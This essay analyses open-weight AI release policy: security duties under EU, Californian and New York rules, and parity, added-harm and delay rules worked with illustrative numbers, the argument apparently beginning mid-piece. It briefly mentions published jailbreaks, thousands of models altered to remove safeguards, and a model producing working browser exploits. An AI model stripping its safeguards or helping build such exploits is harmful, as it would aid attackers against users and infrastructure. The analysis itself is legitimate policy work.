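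A model is exempt from this duty if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. For other models, the duty lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights.

The developer still has to judge the model's systemic risks acceptable before releasing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the Code's requirements to evaluate models, test them adversarially and report serious incidents also apply to open models with systemic risk. It adds that someone who significantly changes a published model's abilities or risks can become the provider of a new model. If that provider keeps the new version private and it is better than every public model, the duty to secure weights should apply again.

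California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum security level, so a developer's security obligations depend largely on its own framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both the Californian law and the EU Code. It lists protections for "unreleased model weights", including encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

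The two documents define those risks differently. The newer one covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But this may make little difference to which models OpenAI publishes, because its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons has almost the same definition as High.

"Unreleased" describes a particular set of weights rather than a whole family of models. A developer that publishes a model trained on filtered biology data still has to guard any unfiltered version it kept. The same should apply to any copy its own testers have retrained to be dangerous.

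New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required cybersecurity protections for frontier models within the developer's control, so it would not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS excluded published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of allowing publication outweighed the risks. In May, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

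The export rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that anyone who wanted to threaten US security would have no incentive to get a weaker closed model. BIS was in effect assuming that r and f in the earlier formula are both 1, meaning that every attacker can get a substitute and that the substitute is at least as useful as the closed model.

| Policy or law | Security while the weights are secret | What allows publication |
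|---|---|---|
| Google | Level 2+ to 4, with exceptions | Benefits that outweigh the risks, and an acceptable remaining risk |
| OpenAI | Security controls for High models | In practice, staying below High even after fine-tuning |
| Meta | Tighter access to High and Critical models | Risk of moderate or lower, even after retraining |
| EU Code of Practice | Protection against chosen attackers, including insiders | Systemic risks that the developer judges acceptable |
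| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework describes | Whatever the developer's framework allows |

### How publishing ends the duty

Under the European and Californian rules, a developer may have to protect a model's weights from criminals and its own staff until it publishes them, but not afterward. Guarding one copy of a public file is pointless. Before publication, security gives the developer time to finish its tests, remove a dangerous ability, let defenders prepare or decide not to publish. If someone steals and posts the weights, the developer loses those choices.

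The duty to secure a model's weights ends when they are published, so it can't prevent a dangerous release. If security were the only requirement, a developer could avoid the cost of SL3 by publishing the weights, which would make them available to the attackers SL3 is meant to keep out. Google, OpenAI, Meta and the EU Code prevent this by separately requiring the developer to show that the release is safe enough. California requires large developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks but lets them set their own thresholds, so a developer with a permissive framework could publish a model that Google or OpenAI would keep closed.

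Because the EU Code exempts models weaker than a public one, one company's release can end another company's duty to protect its model. If open models stay six months behind closed ones, the Code stops requiring protection for each closed model about six months after it appears. A developer that finishes a better closed model every two months would then have about three to guard at any time. If open models were only two months behind, it would have one.

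Relaxing security on a closed model is sensible when an open model is a full substitute. But a closed model could trail the best open model on most tests and still contain far more information about viruses. A developer that compared their average scores could leave the closed model unguarded while its most dangerous ability was still unavailable elsewhere. Comparing the models on each dangerous ability would avoid this but take more testing.

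### Opening a model in stages

Developers have options between keeping weights secret and giving them to everyone. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers should open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. The three work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

Özcan and colleagues base their case partly on inconsistency among developers. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 model, which later outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues accept that those benchmarks don't measure the weapons risk Anthropic was worried about. But without common standards, one company can publish the weights of a model with abilities that another considers too dangerous to release. The researchers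 want government AI safety institutes to set thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons.

Under Özcan and colleagues' proposal, most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the raw weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these options, which would leave most of the world without access.

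A verified download is much riskier than a sandbox, because every recipient has a copy that someone could steal. If 40 institutions each have a 2 percent chance of losing their copy, and the losses are independent, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one copy will be lost. If the developer's systems are at SL3 but a university keeps its copy on an ordinary server, the model is protected only to about SL1.

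Özcan and colleagues want recipients to meet suitable security standards. To keep the weights as well protected as they are with the developer, recipients would have to match the developer's own security, which few universities could afford at SL3. A sandbox therefore seems more practical for the most dangerous models. Some safety research needs direct access to a model's parameters, so the sandbox would have to let researchers inspect and alter them without taking a copy.

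### Green, yellow and red

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, comes close to the argument about attacker tiers. It divides potential users into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on one server
- professional teams, who can retrain all of it
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to a developer's

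According to the framework, an open release exposes a model "to every tier at once". These tiers rank people by what they can do with a model once they have it, whereas RAND's tiers rank operations by the resources available for stealing it. Concordia AI and Z.ai conclude that the threshold for danger should be lower for open models, because an ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous in a model anyone can download. They don't conclude that developers should stop publishing models.

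They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others alter the model | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, admits vetted users, or offers an API while it evaluates publication |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

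The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and how much harm society can absorb. A model could therefore be red one year and green a few years later, if defences improved faster than the threats. A developer can't take back a published model that turns out to be red, so the framework relies on hosting platforms and others to limit the damage.

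In the yellow zone, weight security makes limited openness possible, because a developer can restrict access to selected users only if its security can stop the attackers it is excluding. Once the model moves to green and the developer publishes the weights, that security is no longer needed. The need for security also ends at publication under the EU Code.

The framework's example is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai planned to hold back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks may be enough to finish a set of tests, but it is hardly enough for society to become more resilient. Since publication removes every earlier restriction, a model released in stages still has to be safe enough for full release. The stages reduce risk only if the developer uses the time to fix problems or is prepared to stop the release.

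Z.ai also has a commercial interest in the rules it helped to write. The framework calls for an overall judgement of the four factors but gives no formula, so two companies could reasonably put the same model in different zones. An outside audit would help, but the framework calls for third-party audits and the most intensive testing only when an open model exceeds the closed frontier. Models that equal the frontier need standardised tests, and those well below it need less. Open models usually trail closed ones, so the strictest checks would rarely apply, even to a model that could do serious damage. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on current versions of Firefox, but it was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, so it would not have needed an outside audit.

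## What release rule follows from the comparison?

Google's framework allows it to publish a dangerous model when the benefits outweigh the risks, without explaining how to compare them. The comparison between publication and theft suggests three rules that a developer could follow:

- Parity: publish a model only if the developer would be content to leave its weights unguarded.
- Added harm: publish if the benefits exceed the harm done by people who would not otherwise have had the model.
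- Delay: hold the weights back until defenders have had a set time to prepare.

### Parity

If publishing model weights gives them to every tier of attacker, a developer should publish them only if it would also be willing to leave them on an unlocked server. This rule, parity, doesn't require anyone to estimate who would steal the model or what they would do with it. Outsiders can apply it by comparing a developer's release plans with its security policy, so the developer can't easily talk itself into a release it wants for commercial reasons.

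Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar rule for models that match an expert virologist, under which states would agree never to publish the weights. They would guard such weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they consider protection against a superpower implausible. They also think that publishing weights that can help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use biological weapons.

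Parity ignores the benefits of publication. Suppose guarding a model costs 1 unit of money and prevents 2 units of harm. Guarding it is worthwhile, so parity forbids publishing it, even if publication would bring 30 units of benefit and be the better choice. The rule also becomes stricter as security gets cheaper. A developer that could guard its weights for almost nothing would have reason to guard them against even tiny harms, so parity would let it publish hardly anything.

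### What publication offers everyone else

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, argues that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices, while keeping control of their data and avoiding dependence on one supplier. It also argues that outside researchers can look for flaws, and that defenders can use models comparable to those of attackers. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by August 3, 2026, according to Microsoft, which hosts it. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but opposes banning them.

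*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that the debut of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which approached the best US models, prompted the letter. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to counter any desire in the US government to restrict open models on safety grounds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026).

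Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, and Fireworks AI sells hosting for them. Commey points out that a developer can also gain from publishing a model that undercuts a competitor's product, while misuse harms other people. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't make either side wrong.

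Individual projects show some of the benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a phone model that works without a signal. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that software companies can analyse private code they can't send to an outside provider, though they must then pay for computing, maintenance and checking. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper considers it hard to overstate the value of spreading power and enabling safety research, but also mentions about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have altered to remove their safeguards.

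A cassava model would not help a terrorist, so it could be released even under a rule that treats publication as equivalent to losing the weights to every class of attacker. Models near the frontier are harder cases. For these, the relevant benefit is what the release adds to what people already have. If a comparable open model would appear in six months anyway, publication gives researchers, businesses and attackers about six extra months of use.

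Some benefits don't require publication. For example, a developer can let vetted researchers inspect the weights. Independence is harder to provide this way, because a company that grants access can also withdraw it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He thinks people could stay free without open weights, but that the ways of doing so are fewer and harder.

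Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on July 27 on Anthropic's website. Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. A ban on their use by US businesses would do nothing about misuse, Amodei argued, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. (Alignment risks come from a model acting against its developers' intentions.)

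Tests can show a model's capabilities, but someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Amodei calls open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good, which sounds close to parity. Alexander finds this ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. On a strict reading, Amodei's praise would soon apply only to models well behind the frontier.

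### Added harm, worked for two models

The second rule includes the benefits. A developer should publish if

B > Σ (1 − pᵢ) × uᵢ × Hᵢ

B is the benefit that publication adds. For each attacker tier i, pᵢ is the chance of getting the weights without publication, uᵢ is the share of the model's ability that attackers in the tier can use, and Hᵢ is the extra harm expected from the whole tier if its attackers could use all of the model's ability. The rule is useful because it counts only what publication changes.

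Suppose a developer at SL2 has two models about the size of GLM-5.2. One helps novices make biological weapons, and the other speeds up AI research and mainly attracts state attackers. The numbers in the table are illustrative. The chances of theft and the harm figures are from earlier, and the usable ability is lower for attackers with little money for hardware.

| Attacker | Added access | Usable ability | Possible harm, biology | Possible harm, research | Added harm, biology | Added harm, research |
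|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| OC2 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 40 | 4 | 25.2 | 2.5 |
| OC3 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 15 | 15 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| OC4 | 0.05 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| OC5 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 100 | 100 | 50.6 | 10.8 |

If publishing either model would bring 30 units of benefit, the developer should withhold the biological model and publish the research model. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the benefit stays at 30.

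| Change | Biological model | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51: withhold | 11: publish |
| Possible harm is half as large | 25: publish | 5: publish |
| Possible harm is three times as large | 152: withhold | 32: withhold |
| Filtered training data cuts usable ability in biology to 0.1 for OC1 and OC2 | 13: publish | Not applicable |
| Developer is at SL4 | 64: withhold | 56: withhold |

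For the biological model, the chance of theft by skilled attackers hardly matters, because OC1 and OC2 account for 45 of the 51 units. The verdict depends on how much harm novices would do and how much of the model's ability they could use. A developer could therefore change the verdict by filtering the training data, provided tests after retraining confirmed that the filtering worked.

Under this rule, the developer should publish the research model, largely because the model is poorly secured. If an OC4 attacker's chance of stealing it fell from 95 percent to below about 47 percent, the added harm of publishing would exceed the benefit.

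As before, a fairer comparison is between publication and the security the developer could have had. If the model stayed closed at SL2, thieves would still do about 86 units of harm, compared with 41 at SL4. Publication would lead to 97 units of harm, or 67 after subtracting the benefit. Keeping the model closed at SL4 is therefore best if the extra security costs less than about 26 units.

A similar open model also reduces both the harm and the benefit of a second release. If it is 90 percent as useful to everyone, both fall by 90 percent, and neither verdict changes. A developer can't justify publishing the biological model just by saying that a similar one is already available, because that model also removes most of the benefit. The verdict could change if the existing model were a better substitute for some purposes than for others. If it were 90 percent as good for ordinary work but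 only half as good for biological weapons, publishing the new one would add 25 units of harm and only 3 of benefit.

### Numbers that nobody has

Added harm asks for numbers that nobody has measured. Commey lists six unknowns in a closely related model:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute
- how long defenders need to get one, and at what cost
- how quickly access to a model leads to working protection
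- how many attackers only public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defensive work wider access would produce
- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get permission

Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the weights under the developer's control was best in 31.5 percent of cases in the quarter with the lowest benefits from release, and in 6.5 percent in the quarter with the highest. The assumed benefits mattered at least as much as how fast attackers could find substitutes. Control was best in 7.7 percent of cases when Commey used narrow ranges for the inputs and in 32.3 percent when the ranges were wide.

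The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the verdicts above. Publishing the biological model becomes acceptable if the true harm is about 40 percent below the estimate, and estimates of pandemic risk could easily be wrong by much more than that. The rule is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for deciding whether to publish. Commey suggests that developers name the groups a release would affect, give the evidence for each estimate, and say in advance what would make them reconsider.

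### Do defenders gain as much from hacking models?

The benefit B includes whatever defenders do with the model, so the verdict can depend on whether they gain as much as attackers. According to Commey, they might, because sophisticated attackers have several ways to get a substitute, while a small organisation defending itself often has none. At the rates Commey assumes, 61 percent of sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute within a year. Publication would then extend access to the remaining 39 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of defenders. But amateurs have almost no substitutes, so they would gain even more than defenders.

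Defenders benefited from published weights during the Hugging Face breach in July, when GLM-5.2 did work that hosted models had refused. Running the model on its own machines also let the company keep the evidence, more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, in-house. This was one incident, and no one has measured how often such refusals happen. Commey notes that defenders could instead have a vetted private copy of an unpublished model, or an emergency mode for hosted models. Giving defenders the access they need therefore doesn't always require publishing the weights.

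Having a model also doesn't protect anyone until they have used it to fix something. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it. Each week, each side has some chance of completing its current step, and a better model raises that chance. A step with a 25 percent chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps gives the following average times for one flaw.

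| Who has which model | Weeks until a working exploit | Weeks until the fix ships |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

After a fix ships, users take another nine weeks to install it. Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to about 3. If only the defender has it, the fix usually ships first.

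In the full game, Landolt and colleagues gave both sides successively better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Attacks became about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's losses barely changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one model behind, losses were 28 percent lower than when both had it.

The weekly chances are a weak point, because Landolt and colleagues got them from five simulated experts that all ran on GPT-5.1. The model also has only one defender, though real defenders differ greatly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, whereas power and water systems may go years or decades without a fix. Some of these systems can't stop for an update, and others use software whose maker has gone out of business. A large software company may gain as much from an open hacking model as its attackers do, but a water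 utility almost certainly won't.

### And from biological ones?

The July letter applies its argument about defenders only to cybersecurity and doesn't mention biological weapons. Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers in general, and worries especially about biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. Amodei argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Hendrycks and colleagues add that many viruses still have no cure and that a virus spreads by itself before anyone can respond.

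Publication also adds fewer defenders in biology than in computer security. Anyone who runs a server can use a model to look for the server's weaknesses, but very few people could use one to develop a vaccine. Those people work mainly for companies, universities and governments, and a developer could supply the model to these organizations without publishing the weights. It could do the same for companies that make DNA to order, which can screen requests for dangerous sequences.

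Amodei reasonably wants to settle the matter with tests rather than assumptions, but testing the model alone can't measure how fast the world would produce a vaccine. Based on the existing arguments, attackers would gain more than defenders from a published model that gives strong help with biological weapons.

### Delay

The race between exploits and fixes is also the best argument for the third rule. In Landolt and colleagues' simulations, giving defenders a head start is the best policy 80 to 95 percent of the time for every new AI model they studied. For Mythos Preview, the best head start is 12 weeks when there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks, or 168 days, when there are two. Project Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview for about 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, whereas Z.ai's own partners got two weeks with GLM-5.3.

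The 168-day figure depends on an assumed cost of delay and on a conversion from rounds to weeks that Landolt and colleagues regard as approximate, so it isn't a recommendation. Their game also leaves out defenders who aren't selected for early access.

A head start is useful only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the planned release. Commey gives the probability of this as

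P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the head start in years, μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, and λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes. A rate of 2 means an average wait of half a year. The first two rows of the table use Commey's illustrative rates for a typical case, and the third is Commey's example of an almost worthless head start. The last row assumes that a biological defence takes five years.

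| Case | Average time to deploy a defence | Average time to find a substitute | Head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 months | 13 months | 6 months | 60% |
| Software, short head start | 5 months | 13 months | 2 weeks | 9% |
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| Biology | 5 years | 13 months | 6 months | 8% |

In the biological case, even an unlimited head start would raise defenders' chance of finishing in time to only 17 percent, because attackers would usually find a substitute first. Defenders would have better prospects if the developer were worried only about novices who can't get a substitute. But a six-month head start would still give them only a 10 percent chance, and they would need about three and a half years to reach 50 percent.

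A fixed date is therefore a poor choice for either kind of model. Commey recommends tying release to milestones, such as tested fixes and support for organisations that can't produce their own fixes. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends stricter screening of DNA orders, which could be one milestone for biological models. Adequate biological defences could take so long to develop that waiting for them would amount to not publishing the model.

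### Waiting for a first limited harm

Alexander advises letting developers publish weights and restricting publication only after hackers have done visible damage. The argument is that governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. On this view, campaigners who demand precautions now would probably lose, and would use up influence they could save for the danger of an AI takeover.

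Alexander extends this argument to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most such attacks fail, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would presumably make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An early AI-assisted attack might therefore kill two people instead of one, and governments would panic and impose restrictions before anything much worse happened.

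Alexander also gives the best objection to this. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack during the short period when AI helps only a little. If that period lasts six months and people attempt an average of one AI-assisted attack a year, there is a 61 percent chance that none happens in that time. At four a year, the chance is 14 percent. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, but this answers the objection only if they become much more frequent. Alexander also thinks that hacking alone would be enough to get people's attention, which assumes that alarm about hacking would lead to rules on biology too.

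A government might also take months to respond to the first attack, and during that time developers could publish models more dangerous than the one the attackers used. Supporters of open models also have a reason not to wait for an attack. Özcan and colleagues warn that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models and end openness.

Alexander's advice is about how campaigners should use their influence. It doesn't give a developer a reason to publish a dangerous model, since a developer can withhold its own model without persuading anyone else.

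### Which rule for which model?

Parity seems most useful for deciding when a developer must justify publishing a model's weights. If a developer guards a model for safety reasons, it should have to show that the benefits of publishing exceed the added harm. The burden should fall on publication because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back published weights.

If a model's main danger is hacking, the developer should give defenders access first and publish the weights once defenders have deployed the most important fixes. Waiting longer achieves little if attackers are about to get an equivalent model elsewhere. If a model could help novices make biological weapons, the developer should withhold the weights unless tests show that the model would give novices little help even after an attacker retrained it. The developer can measure that help much more easily than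 the risk of a pandemic.

For a model that speeds up AI research, the developer should improve its security before deciding.
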